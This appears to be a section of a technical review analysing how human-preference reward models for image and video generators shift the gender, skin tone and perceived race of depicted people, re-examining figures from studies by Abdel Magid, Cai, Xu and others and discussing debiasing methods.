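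The effect of body shape was harder to isolate because stretching an image also distorts it. Xu changed the torso width in 54 SDXL images to between 0.8 and 1.2 times the original. The LAION predictor, PickScore and ImageReward all scored the unaltered body highest. Scores fell as distortion increased (a correlation of −0.396) and had almost no correlation with measured body width (0.004), so the result may reflect distortion rather than a preference for average bodies.

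The second correlation is weak evidence about body shape, because the measure of width barely responded to the stretching (R² = 0.02). The correlation would probably have been close to zero even if the scorers strongly preferred thin people. Xu accepts that the measure failed and makes no claim about bias in body shape.

Xu also tested the reward models on 311 photographs of 62 athletes, using body shapes estimated with a three-dimensional model. Scores from the LAION predictor and HPSv2 differed significantly by body shape, but these differences disappeared after the analysis accounted for height, sex and type of sport. Weightlifters and other strength athletes differ from other athletes in clothes and surroundings as well as build. With only 62 people, the analysis could easily miss a moderate preference.

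### Testing the penalty by ethnic group

Xu divided the 210 photographs into FairFace's seven ethnic groups, with about 30 faces in each, and tested whether the penalty for altered images or the preference for lighter or darker versions varied between groups.

Seven groups form 21 pairs, so the largest difference between any two groups will often look significant by chance. For the LAION predictor, the difference between East Asian and Indian faces had a p-value of 0.014. Xu therefore compared the spread across all seven groups with the spread after randomly shuffling the group labels. The differences for the LAION predictor were not significant by that test. Of eight such tests on the four scorers, two remained significant after correction, both for HPSv2 (p = 0.024 each).

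HPSv2 gave higher scores to lighter versions of White and Middle Eastern faces and to darker versions of Black faces. On these photographs, it would tend to exaggerate differences in skin tone between groups instead of making everyone lighter. But the raw differences in score are small, and 30 faces per group leave a lot of uncertainty. The lack of significant differences for the other scorers is only weak evidence that they treat all groups alike.

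### Skin lightness and perceived race

A White man in a darkened photograph usually still looks White, perhaps tanned or in the shade, because viewers also judge race by facial features and hair, which have not changed. Xu's experiment can therefore show how a scorer responds to lighter or darker skin, but not how it responds to a Black man compared with a White man. Xu says the results neither confirm nor refute the rankings by Abdel Magid and colleagues.

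*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* shows that the visual features of CLIP-based rewards encode perceived demographics. HPS could therefore give images of White people higher scores because of facial features or hair, even if lightening a face hardly changed its score.

A preference for unaltered or realistic images can also be mistaken for a racial preference. Suppose a researcher edits photographs of White people to create matched images of Black people. If the scorer deducts 0.07 for any edit, it will appear to favour White people by 0.07 even if race has no effect on its scores. The same problem arises without editing if a generator draws some groups less realistically than others.

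Fine-tuning with a reward model that prefers realistic images would reduce the share of the group that the generator draws badly, even if the reward model had no direct preference for White faces. Improving the generator so that it draws every group equally well would remove a gap caused by realism, but any direct preference for White faces would remain.

### What could settle the dispute

A decisive test would change all the visible cues of race together while keeping pose, clothes, lighting, background and image quality the same. Researchers should edit images from White to Black and from Black to White, so that any score penalty for editing cancels out. They should also replace some people with others of the same race and gender, to measure how much scores vary between individuals and how much the editing itself affects scores. They could check that human raters perceive the intended race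 and cannot tell which image in a pair is the original.

Matching also makes the test more precise. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, measuring a racial gap to within ±0.05 takes about 3,070 unrelated images from each group. If the scores of matched images have a correlation of 0.9, about 310 pairs are enough.

The test would have to include photographs and images from several generators, with separate results for each, because Xu found such different responses to real and synthetic faces. It should use prompts that people give to image generators and name the exact version of every scorer. It should report differences relative to the spread of scores among a generator's images for a single prompt, because GRPO and best-of-n selection act on that spread. It should also report the spread within each group, which also affects how the groups' shares change.

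## What happens when single images are optimised for reward

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used reward models to optimise images one at a time, by adjusting each image's starting noise, and tracked how the people in them changed. Optimising for PickScore made many pictures sexual, especially pictures of women. Optimising for HPS or ImageReward turned most people whom a classifier had labelled Asian, Black or Latino into people it labelled White. Both effects are large, but they are weaker evidence about fine-tuning than their size suggests, because they come from optimising individual images.

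### How the optimisation works

The experiments use a form of noise optimisation that Eyring, Karthik and colleagues introduced in *ReNO* (2024). The program generates an image, calculates how to change the starting noise so that the reward rises, changes it slightly and generates again. Each round applies this update:

new ε = ε + η ∇[ K(ε) + λ R(G(ε, prompt), prompt) ]

Here ε is the noise, G is the generator, whose weights stay fixed, and R is the reward model. The gradient ∇ points in the direction in which the bracketed quantity rises fastest. The step size is η, and λ is the weight of the reward. If λ is negative, the program lowers the reward rather than raises it.

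K keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise:

K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

The noise contains d values, and ‖ε‖ is its length. K is highest when the squared length is d − 1, which is typical of random noise. But K does not depend on the noise's direction, so it does nothing to keep the same person in the picture. A second safeguard limits the size of each gradient. For a 512-pixel image from these generators, the noise typically has a length of about 128. Even with the limit, 50 steps in a constant direction could move the noise by about 200, and 100 steps by more than 400.

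Sending gradients through dozens of denoising steps is slow and unstable, so ReNO uses existing generators that produce an image in one step. Abdel Magid's team used three of them: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD. Eyring's team combine four rewards and stop after at most 50 optimisation steps, because the noise that scores highest might do so through a flaw in one reward model. Abdel Magid's team ran 100 steps and tested each reward separately. Separate testing isolates each reward's effect, but this setup optimises harder than Eyring's team recommend.

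The learned rewards were PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor. As a control, Abdel Magid and colleagues added a reward called "incompression", which depends only on the amount of fine detail and uses no learned data. The main text describes it as rewarding more fine detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards less. They acknowledge that even this reward could favour certain visual features.

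### Sexualised images

Every prompt in the first experiment named a gender, and most also named a race, an activity or both, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". The 35 activities and settings included eating a pizza, holding a book and running on the beach. None of the prompts asked for sexual content.

Optimising for PickScore raised the NSFW rate by an average of 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men. The paper reports these figures as "19%" and "7%", but they are percentage points because its measure scores each image 1 if the NSFW classifier flags it and 0 otherwise, then averages the change from before to after. So at least 19% of the images of women went from unflagged to flagged. The paper's text doesn't give the starting rates needed to calculate the relative increase. The largest rise for any pairing of reward and generator was 25 points,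 for PickScore with PixArt-α.

PickScore also increased the share of bare skin 2.3 times as much for women as for men. This measure doesn't rely on the NSFW classifier, so a classifier that flags women too readily can't explain the whole gender gap. The published examples show people losing clothes, adopting sexualised poses and ending up naked. ImageReward and the LAION predictor produced similar gender gaps in the NSFW rate on SD-Turbo.

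PickScore raised both measures more than any other reward, including the control, so noise optimisation alone doesn't account for PickScore's full effect. The paper shows the control's values only in a chart. The supplement's formula implies that the control rewarded smoother images. If so, it may itself have favoured bare skin over patterned clothes, which would make PickScore's larger effect more convincing.

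PickScore and HPS use CLIP networks of the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from their training. The audit of Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's training data, couldn't establish whether users preferred the sexual images in it, but this experiment suggests that PickScore learned to score such images higher.

The cause of the gap between women and men is harder to identify. PickScore might reward bare skin more in pictures of women, or it might reward it equally in both sexes while the generators, trained on images from the web, produce it more readily in pictures of women. Using PickScore to score matched pictures of clothed and less clothed people of both sexes would help separate these explanations.

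### Finding noise that produces a particular group

The second experiment used prompts that named an occupation but no race, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Abdel Magid's team needed starting images of different groups to see whether optimisation changed who appeared. Generators rarely draw some groups for these prompts, so the team adapted an earlier method, SeedSelect, to search for noise that would produce them.

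For each combination of four races, two genders and 15 occupations, they used FLUX.1-dev to make three reference images from a prompt that named the race and gender. They then adjusted random noise until the resulting image was similar to the references, as measured by CLIP. They also steered the image towards descriptions such as "Black female doctor" and away from others, including the opposite gender and "two people".

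Searching directly with the neutral prompt often failed, so the team searched in two stages. The first 200 steps used a prompt that named the gender, such as "photo of a female doctor". The next 200 used the neutral prompt, so that only the noise could determine the person's race and gender.

The search still often failed to produce an image labelled with the intended race. The classifier labelled 1,114 of the 1,800 starting images White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino. If the team searched equally often for each race, at least 664 of the images labelled White came from searches for another race. Either the generator had defaulted to a White person or the classifier had mislabelled the image. The team grouped the images by these labels, not by the race it had searched for.

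Some of the prompts may not have been neutral about gender. For eight of the 15 occupations, the supplement's list of settings includes a slot for "her" or "his", as in a chef cooking in "her kitchen". The templates suggest the pronoun stayed in the prompt during reward optimisation. If so, it would have discouraged changes in the gender of the people depicted, though it shouldn't have affected their race.

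### Changes in perceived race

On average, 89.2% of the images that started as Asian, Black or Latino became White when the team optimised for HPS, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. These averages give the three groups equal weight, although there were about six times as many Black as Latino starting images. Counting every image equally gives 88%, 79% and 35%.

Images can also change in the other direction, so the table includes the overall share labelled White, calculated from the study's transition rates. That share was 62% before optimisation.

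| Reward | Non-White to White | White to non-White | White share, reward maximised | White share, reward minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% | 0.9% | 95% | 52% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 3.3% | 90% | 63% |
| CLIP | 36.2% | 13.4% | 67% | 60% |
| PickScore | 21.0% | 21.6% | 54% | 63% |
| LAION predictor | 19.9% | 36.4% | 44% | 66% |
| Control | 19.6% | 9.7% | 61% | 62% |

The control turned about a fifth of the non-White images White without changing the overall share much. Maximising PickScore or the LAION predictor turned about as many non-White images White but moved many more White images into other groups, so the White share fell. Convergence towards White people is therefore strong for HPS and ImageReward and modest for CLIP, but isn't a general result of optimising for human preference.

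The weights that both teams used make ImageReward about eight times as strong as PickScore, according to Eyring and colleagues' comparison of the reward scales. The limit on gradients reduces this difference but may not remove it. HPS caused the most convergence with only a quarter of ImageReward's weight, so weight can't be the main explanation for the ranking.

ReNO uses HPSv2.1 by default, which suggests that Abdel Magid's team did too. That would make the conflict over matched images more direct, because Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.1 gave White people the second-lowest scores of seven groups. HPSv2.1 may score images from one-step generators differently from the FLUX images that Cai's team tested.

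A standard diversity score could miss this convergence. When Eyring's team optimised SD-Turbo images for all four of their rewards, the average visual similarity between images for the same prompt fell from 0.382 to 0.246. Lower similarity means more variety, but the measure covers the whole picture, so it could fall because backgrounds and layouts became more varied, even as almost everyone in the pictures came to look White.

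### Changes in perceived gender

Optimising for ImageReward changed the label of 38.6% of the women to male, and optimising for CLIP changed 25.8%. (The paper's introduction gives these as more than 39% and 26%.) The rate was 16.2% for HPS, 11.1% for PickScore, 8.8% for the control and 8.3% for the LAION predictor.

Some images of men also changed to show women. Overall, the share of women fell from 48.5% to 35% with ImageReward and 43% with CLIP, compared with 46% for the control. It stayed between 47% and 49% with the other three rewards, including HPS, which had the strongest effect on race.

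### What happened when the reward was minimised

If a reward model favours White people, lowering the reward should make them less common. This happened with HPS, where minimising the reward reduced the White share from 62% to 52%. Minimising it also turned 16.2% of the images of White people into images of Black people, compared with 0.2% when maximising it.

Abdel Magid and colleagues interpret the results of maximising and minimising reward together as evidence of consistent demographic preferences in the reward models. That interpretation suits HPS better than ImageReward. Minimising ImageReward turned 6.9% of the White images Black, whereas maximising it turned none. But minimising it also turned about 30% of the non-White images White, so the overall share of White images stayed almost the same.

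Maximising HPS lowered the share of women to 47%, and minimising it lowered the share to 40%. If HPS scored one gender higher, the share should rise in one case and fall in the other, so the direction of a change alone can mislead. Minimising a reward may also damage the image, which could make the labels less reliable.

### Did the people change, or only their labels?

The classifier and several of the rewards use CLIP, so optimisation could have changed the classifier's labels more than the people's appearance. The pattern across rewards makes this an unlikely explanation for the main result. The LAION predictor uses the same size of CLIP network as the classifier, so optimising for it was most likely to disturb the labels, yet it converted no more non-White people to White than the control did. ImageReward, which doesn't use CLIP, converted 76.1% of non-White people. HPS and PickScore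 use the same size of network but had opposite effects on the White share. The published examples also show visible changes in faces and skin, although a few chosen examples can't show how often such changes occur.

The LAION result is less certain, because the apparent shift away from White people could partly come from changes in features that LAION shares with the classifier.

The search for starting noise could also make the labels misleading. Like the labelling, it used CLIP, so it may have found images with details that CLIP associates with Black people even though a viewer would see someone White. Later optimisation could remove those details, changing the label from Black to White while the person looked the same. Having people label a random sample of images before and after optimisation would show how often this happened.

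### Unstable starting points

Before reward optimisation began, the search had adjusted the noise for 400 steps. The resulting noise may lie in a small region that produces a Black doctor, surrounded by noise that produces White doctors. Any further change could then return the image to the generator's usual output, even if the reward model had no racial preference.

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) show in *MIRA* that tiny changes to the starting noise can produce markedly different images for the same prompt. They also prove that keeping two noise vectors close doesn't guarantee similar images. They worked with multi-step generators, so one-step generators could be more or less sensitive.

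The control, which started from the same kind of noise, partly addresses this concern. It preserved the depicted race in 88% of the images of Black people and 82% of the images of Asian people. HPS preserved it in 12% of the images of Black people and none of the images of Asian people. PickScore preserved it in 91% of the images of Black people, so using a learned reward with a neutral prompt doesn't inevitably erase the starting group.

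But the study doesn't report how far each reward moved the noise. If the control moved it less than HPS did, its images would be more stable for that reason alone. The control also doesn't depend on the prompt, whereas HPS and ImageReward could favour a more typical picture of a doctor, and these generators' typical doctor is usually White. A better control would move the noise as far as HPS did but in a random direction. The team could also test the few images of non-White people that the generators produce from ordinary random noise.

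### From noise to weights

Noise optimisation can imitate fine-tuning even when the generator's weights stay fixed. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise Hypernetworks* that a suitable distribution of starting noise makes an unchanged generator produce the same reweighted distribution of images that KL-penalised fine-tuning aims for. They train a small network to turn random noise into noise from approximately that distribution. Noise that leads to a high-reward image becomes more common, but low-reward images remain possible.

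ReNO instead follows the reward gradient for each image separately. Suppose 20% of a generator's doctors are Black and their images earn 0.5 less reward than the other images. With β = 1, KL-penalised fine-tuning would lower their share to 13.2%. Following the gradient could turn nearly all of the Black doctors White if the reward rises steadily as the images change, or none of them if it first has to fall. The 89.2% for HPS therefore indicates a direction in which the reward can shift images, but doesn't predict how much fine-tuning would change a group's share.

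Eyring and colleagues also show that changing the noise distribution can't produce a larger KL divergence in the images than in the noise. They approximate the divergence in the noise as half the average squared length of the change. Under that approximation, changing every starting noise by a length of 0.2 could alter a group's share by at most 10 percentage points. A change of 0.5, the most ReNO can make in its first step, could alter it by up to 25 points. After 100 steps, the bound would be too loose to rule out large shifts.

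Fine-tuning could have a smaller effect than ReNO because many developers stop training early or penalise distance from the base model. It could also have a larger effect, because changing the weights can make a generator produce images that the base model would hardly ever produce from ordinary noise, and the new behaviour can spread to prompts that the developer never used in training.

Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that any use of these reward models, including fine-tuning and best-of-n selection, applies a demographically skewed filter. They write in their supplement that they lacked the computing and space to explore training and fine-tuning more fully. Testing best-of-n selection would take much less computing. They could generate four images per prompt from ordinary random noise, leaving the generator unchanged, and compare the people in the highest-scoring image with those in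 all four.

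## How fine-tuning changed the people that models depict

Measuring how far a reward shifts the overall mix of people a generator depicts requires changing the generator's weights, since optimising single images can show only the direction of the push. Experiments that changed the weights have produced shifts that differ in both direction and size.

### Skin tone after tuning on ImageReward

In an early study, *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024), a team at Pinterest and MIT tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward, using a policy-gradient method and about 1.5 million user-written prompts. They tested the tuned model on portraits of people in 100 occupations and on 200 prompts that describe people with random objects. A classifier sorted the people into four skin tones, from dark to light, and the team calculated how far the distribution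 was from equal shares.

That distance rose from 0.567 to 0.659, on a scale where 0.866 means everyone has the same skin tone. If one tone dominated and the other three were equally common, this would be a rise in the dominant tone's share from 74% to 82%. The distance does not show which tone became more common, but Stable Diffusion already tended to draw people with lighter skin, so a further shift in that direction is the most likely explanation.

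In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also used the algorithm with a reward for drawing two requested objects together, and the distance hardly changed, from 0.567 to 0.575. Both runs included some ordinary training on LAION images with high aesthetic scores, so neither the algorithm nor those images can easily explain the larger change. The comparison is weaker than it first appears, though, because training on object prompts such as "an apple next to an avocado" gave the generator little reason to change how it draws people.

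Brighter lighting could also explain part of the change. If the people changed, the result would fit the noise-optimisation experiment, in which ImageReward turned most non-White people White. It would also be compatible with Xu's finding that ImageReward has no significant preference for lighter or darker versions of the same face, since the tuned model could be drawing different people.

Zhang's team call the loss an "alignment tax", a term from language-model research for what a model loses in one respect when developers tune it for another. They largely avoided it by adding a reward for varied skin tones. Their human raters could not have noticed the loss because they compared only two images at a time.

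### A video model tuned on three rewards

Cai and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward better. They started with a video generator distilled from VideoCrafter2, meaning it was trained to do in a few steps what VideoCrafter2 does in many. They then tuned three versions of it, one each on HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. Because these scorers rate still images, they scored individual frames during training, and the gradient of the score adjusted the generator's weights, much as in ReFL and DRaFT.

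To measure gender, the team used prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". Each model produced 2,940 videos, ten for each combination of 42 activities and seven ethnic groups. Three vision-language models labelled 16 frames from each video, and a majority vote decided the video's label. The combined gender label matched the majority of three human annotators 99% of the time in a check on 400 videos.

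The paper reports men-minus-women scores. Adding 1 to a score and halving the result gives the share of men, shown here in percent:

| Ethnicity in the prompt | Before tuning | HPSv2.0 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 89.6 | 98.3 | 56.6 | 67.1 |
| Black | 88.8 | 96.1 | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| Latino | 93.5 | 98.3 | 68.7 | 86.0 |
| East Asian | 85.6 | 92.5 | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 89.7 | 96.1 | 68.1 | 72.7 |
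| Indian | 93.2 | 95.0 | 57.3 | 62.5 |
| Middle Eastern | 90.4 | 92.7 | 58.9 | 67.6 |
| Average | 90.2 | 95.6 | 61.3 | 68.6 |

(For Latino people before tuning, the paper's main results print a score of 0.809, but two other tables give 0.869, which fits the reported average better. The table uses 0.869.)

Fine-tuning with HPSv2.0 cut the share of women among the people depicted from 9.8% to 4.4%, while HPSv2.1 raised it to 38.7% and PickScore to 31.4%. The changes in the average share are unlikely to be chance variation between activities (p = 0.0003 for HPSv2.0 and below 0.001 for the other two). With HPSv2.0, the changes for Indian and Middle Eastern people were not significant on their own.

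These tests compare the same 42 activities before and after fine-tuning, so they account for differences between prompts but not between training runs. A second run on the same reward might produce a somewhat different share of men. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 29-point drop in that share with HPSv2.1 or the 22-point drop with PickScore. The rise with HPSv2.0 was only about 5 points, so differences between runs could matter more there.

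### Score gaps and the size of the shift

The shifts in the share of men match the average score gaps that Cai's team measured on matched FLUX images in direction, but not in size. HPSv2.0 scored images of men 0.60 standard deviations higher than images of women, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored images of women higher by 0.10 and 0.12. Yet tuning on HPSv2.0 changed the share of men least.

Part of this is a ceiling effect, since a generator that already draws 90% men can add at most ten percentage points. The ratio of women to men doesn't have this limit. HPSv2.0 divided the ratio by 2.4, while HPSv2.1 multiplied it by 5.8 and PickScore by 4.2. So HPSv2.1 and PickScore still had larger effects, despite their small gaps.

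Within individual ethnic groups, PickScore's preferences on the matched images correspond even less well to the changes after tuning. PickScore favoured men among Indian people and favoured women most strongly among Latino people. Yet after tuning on PickScore, the share of men fell most among Indian people, by 31 points, and least among Latino people, by 7 points.

One possible reason is that the matched images came from FLUX, and the tuned generator depicts people differently. The reward may also be higher for features that are more common in this generator's videos of women, such as softer light or a tidier background. Tuning would then raise women's share regardless of the score gap on FLUX images. It could also do so if scores vary more among women than among men. Scoring the base generator's own videos and grouping them by perceived gender would help distinguish these explanations.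 Until then, a gap measured on another generator's images is weak evidence of how much fine-tuning will change the gender mix.

### Recalculating the ethnic shares

To measure ethnicity, Cai's team used 42 prompts that said only "a person", which gave 420 videos per model. For each of seven groups, they report a deviation, defined as the group's share minus one seventh. No share can be below zero, so no deviation can be below −0.143. But many published values are lower, including −0.238 for Black people before tuning and −0.429 for Middle Eastern people after tuning on HPSv2.1.

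The numbers make sense if the team instead subtracted 1/k, where k is the number of groups that appeared at all in a model's videos. Before tuning, four groups appeared, with published deviations of 0.6405, −0.2381, −0.2333 and −0.1690. Adding 0.25 to each gives shares of 89.0%, 1.2%, 1.7% and 8.1%, which sum to 100%. Multiplying the shares by 420 gives whole numbers of videos (374, 5, 7 and 34), and the same method gives whole numbers for all three tuned models. The shares and counts below are calculated this way from the paper's tables, and the paper does not print them itself.

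| | Before tuning | HPSv2.0 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published deviation, White people | +0.641 | +0.367 | +0.429 | +0.683 |
| Groups that appeared | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Recalculated White share | 89.0% | 86.7% | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| White people (videos) | 374 | 364 | 390 | 371 |
| Middle Eastern people (videos) | 34 | 56 | 30 | 36 |
| Black people (videos) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| East Asian people (videos) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
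| Latino people (videos) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Tuning on HPSv2.1 raised the share of White people by about four points and reduced the number of videos of Black people from five to zero. The paper says this tuning improved the balance for both groups, because the deviation for White people fell from 0.641 to 0.429. The deviation fell because the baseline rose from a quarter to a half when two groups disappeared. The paper also cites a deviation of −0.4352 for Latino people as a sharp loss of representation, but in the table that number is the change in their gender score.

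For HPSv2.0, the published deviation for White people fell by 0.27, while their share fell by only 2.4 points. Most of that fall in deviation is a change of baseline, but it is still one of the largest effects on ethnicity in the paper's significance tests.

None of the three changes in the White share is clearly distinguishable from chance. With 420 videos per model, the margin of error on a difference is about ±4 points, and it would be wider if videos from the same prompt resemble one another. Changes in Simpson's index, which does not depend on the baseline, were small and also not significant for any of the three rewards.

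The disappearance of the smallest groups is better evidence of drift. Before tuning, 12 of the 420 videos showed people labelled Black or East Asian, and after tuning on either version of HPSv2, none did. Chance would rarely produce such a difference. But the 12 videos may have come from only two or three activities, and the ethnicity labels matched the human majority in only 83% of the checked videos, so mislabelling could easily have added or removed a dozen.

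The number of groups is even less reliable. The same paper's statistical appendix gives slightly different deviations, and the same calculation then gives five groups before tuning and two, three and five after. The third group under HPSv2.1 comes from a single video labelled Latino. PickScore's apparent gain in diversity, from four groups to five, disappears with these figures, so the paper has little basis for describing PickScore's mix as the most equitable. It is fairer to say that PickScore left the ethnic mix about as White as it was.

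The ethnic results also do not consistently follow the scores on matched images. HPSv2.0 had scored images of Middle Eastern people highest and those of White people lowest, and after tuning the Middle Eastern share rose from 8.1% to 13.3%. But HPSv2.1 had scored images of Latino people highest, and the number of videos showing them stayed at zero or one.

### Two pairs of public models

Cai and colleagues also compared two released video generators with their base models. InstructVideo is ModelScope tuned on HPSv2.0. T2V-Turbo was built from VideoCrafter2 using HPSv2.1 and two models that score whole clips against text. The shares of White people are recalculated as above.

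| Base and tuned model | Men before | Men after | White people before | White people after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope, InstructVideo | 74.1% | 76.5% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| VideoCrafter2, T2V-Turbo | 87.9% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

InstructVideo raised the share of men, as expected from HPSv2.0, but the increase was small and not significant (p = 0.11). Among prompts that named Black people, the share of men rose significantly, from 70% to 76%, but this was one of only three significant results in 14 tests, and the paper does not correct for multiple testing. Overall, the result is close to null, whereas the same reward had a clear effect in the controlled experiment.

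The share of men rose by 3.6 points (p = 0.009) in T2V-Turbo, whereas it fell by 29 points in the controlled run on HPSv2.1 alone. Distillation may account for much of the rise, because the distilled generator that Cai's team started from already produced 90.2% men. HPSv2.1 may have failed to lower the share because the two clip-scoring rewards outweighed it, or because the developers gave it less weight. Knowing that the developers used HPSv2.1 would not have been enough to predict which way the gender balance moved.

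The paper also credits T2V-Turbo with reducing the dominance of White people, since their deviation fell from 0.69 to 0.64. But the baseline changed here too, because Black people no longer appeared. The recalculated White share is almost the same before and after.

### Steadier people from frame to frame

A video generator can also change a person's apparent gender or ethnicity partway through a clip. To measure this, Cai's team calculated the percentage of frames in each video whose label matched the video's overall label. They also counted the videos in which every frame had the same label.

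| | Before tuning | HPSv2.0 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching frames, gender | 97.6% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Matching frames, ethnicity | 89.0% | 93.1% | 96.3% | 94.1% |
| Same gender label throughout | 88.5% | 98.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Same ethnicity label throughout | 56.7% | 70.5% | 83.3% | 75.6% |

All three rewards made the labels steadier. Cai and colleagues argue that this can entrench bias, because a stereotyped portrayal looks more natural in a smooth, consistent video. Their concern is reasonable for HPSv2.0, which also made the generator draw more men. But HPSv2.1 and PickScore made the labels steadier while bringing the gender shares closer to equal, so steadiness alone is not a sign of bias.

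It may also reflect clearer pictures. Preference rewards favour sharp, well-lit faces, which the labelling models would classify more consistently. If some of the 12 people labelled Black or East Asian before tuning were blurry or ambiguous figures, sharper video could have changed their labels without changing whom the generator tends to draw. Having people label those 12 videos, and videos of the same activities after tuning, would be an easy way to check.

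### Still-image models after GRPO

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from one training method and may not apply to reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* reports that preference tuning reduced the entropy of race and gender in images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5. This is direct evidence of reduced demographic diversity in still images, although entropy does not show which groups appeared less often.

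In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, the faces FLUX.1-dev generated became more alike after tuning on HPSv2.1, but the experiment cannot measure demographic drift in the usual sense because it used no neutral prompts. Its 800 face prompts specified age, ethnicity and gender along with a facial feature, as in a portrait of an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows.

Faces generated from prompts for different ethnic groups may converge because the tuned generator has begun to ignore the requested ethnicity, which would be the more serious problem. They could also converge if it still draws the requested groups but gives everyone similar proportions and the same flawless skin. The average similarity between faces rises in both cases. Running an ethnicity classifier on the images and comparing its labels with the prompts would show which had happened.

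One method in the same study, SRPO, did not have this effect when HPSv2.1 was the reward. Chen's team ran it for only 20 steps, and it lowered face similarity from 0.280 to 0.259, while the 300-step runs of DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO raised it. But SRPO also lowered the HPSv2.1 score from the base model's 0.310 to 0.296, and the other two methods raised it to 0.361 and 0.367. The comparison therefore doesn't show that SRPO can improve this score without losing variety. When the team added CLIP as a second reward, SRPO's face similarity rose to 0.306, while that of the other two methods fell slightly below the base model's, so a reward combination that preserves variety under one training method may not do so under another.

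GRPO does not inherently make the people a generator depicts less diverse. In *HoloFair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it with a reward for demographic balance and raised a fairness index for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.521 to 0.677.

### Narrowing one skew and widening another

Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that reward models tend to favour dominant groups over minorities, and they expect this to limit diversity in any generator optimised for such rewards. The skin-tone result for ImageReward and the gender result for HPSv2.0 fit that view, but the gender results for HPSv2.1 and PickScore do not. Women were the minority in the base video generator, and tuning on either of these two rewards roughly tripled or quadrupled their share. The demographic shift depends on the particular reward, and even two versions of the same scorer can move the same generator in opposite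 directions.

A biased reward can still move a generator towards equal shares of women and men if its bias is opposite to the base model's. HPSv2.1 multiplied the ratio of women to men by 5.8, which brought the shares closer together in a generator that started with 10% women. The same factor would take a generator that started with equal shares to 85% women, and PickScore's factor would take it to 81%. HPSv2.0 made the video generator's imbalance worse, but its factor would bring a generator that drew 70% women almost exactly to an even split.

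## Changing the reward to keep demographic balance

Developers can try to prevent demographic drift by changing the reward that causes it. They can remove the reward's demographic biases, deliberately give higher scores to images of a group that the base model rarely draws, or score the mix of people across a set of images. In most published tests, these changes made the mix more balanced with little measured loss of quality. However, the gains were uneven across prompts, and few of the studies measured whether the tuned generator still drew the person described in the prompt.

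### Hiding demographics from the reward

A CLIP-based reward model turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and calculates a score from them. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* proposes removing the part of those features that reveals perceived race or gender before the model calculates the score.

The method starts with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to predict a demographic label. The weights form a vector, w, which points in the direction that best separates the groups for the probe. If w has length 1 and f is the image's feature vector, the filtered features are

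f′ = f − (f · w) w

This operation is an orthogonal projection. It removes whatever lies along w and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

Suppose there are only two features, the probe's direction w is (0.6, 0.8), and the score is the first feature plus half the second. A picture of a man has features f = (2, 1) and scores 2.5. A matching picture of a woman has features f = (0.8, −0.6) and scores 0.5. For the man, f · w is 2, so the filter subtracts 2w = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the woman, f · w is 0, so nothing changes. Both pictures now score 0.5. A sharper picture of the woman, at (1.6, −1.2), still scores 1.0, so picture quality still affects the reward.

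On SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the filter restored most of the race and gender entropy that preference tuning had removed. It also preserved prompt fidelity and quality as measured by other reward models. Developers need demographic labels only to train the probe, not during fine-tuning.

The filter does not aim for equal shares. A reward that treats two groups identically leaves their shares where the base model put them.

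A linear projection can also leave part of a preference in place. Suppose images of men average 1 higher than images of women on each of two independent features, but the second feature has twice the standard deviation within each group. The best linear classifier gives the second feature only a quarter of the first one's weight, because it is less reliable. Removing the classifier's direction leaves a gap of 0.71 on the second feature, so a scorer that relies on this feature would still favour men. A second probe could find the remaining gap, but each further projection discards more of the information that the reward uses to measure quality. Even if the average scores became equal, a group whose scores vary more could still grow as a share of the generated images.

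A reward that cannot detect gender creates a different problem when the prompt specifies gender. For the prompt "a female doctor", it cannot score a picture of a woman higher than a picture of a man because of her gender. A general measure of prompt fidelity could miss this problem, because gender is a small part of most prompts.

### Skewing the reward on purpose

Since a neutral reward keeps the base model's imbalance, a developer might prefer a reward that counteracts it. Cai and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of people in preference data, training reward models on that data, and using them to tune a video generator. A reward favoring women reportedly cut the share of men from 90% to 65%, while one favoring men raised it to 98%. Each reward changed the ratio of women to men by a factor of about five, although the share of men moved by 25 percentage points in one case and 8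 in the other.

The group-share formula predicts that a neutral reward would keep the groups' shares the same. It therefore doesn't support one argument for skewing the reward, which is that a neutral reward would reinforce the base model's imbalance.

Real training could still make the imbalance worse. The majority's share can grow even when the reward favours no group, as in the simplified learner that Sinha and colleagues studied. It could also grow if the base model draws the majority more skilfully or in softer light. "Preserve" therefore better describes what a neutral reward does in theory. Several training runs with such a reward would show whether "reinforce" is more accurate in practice.

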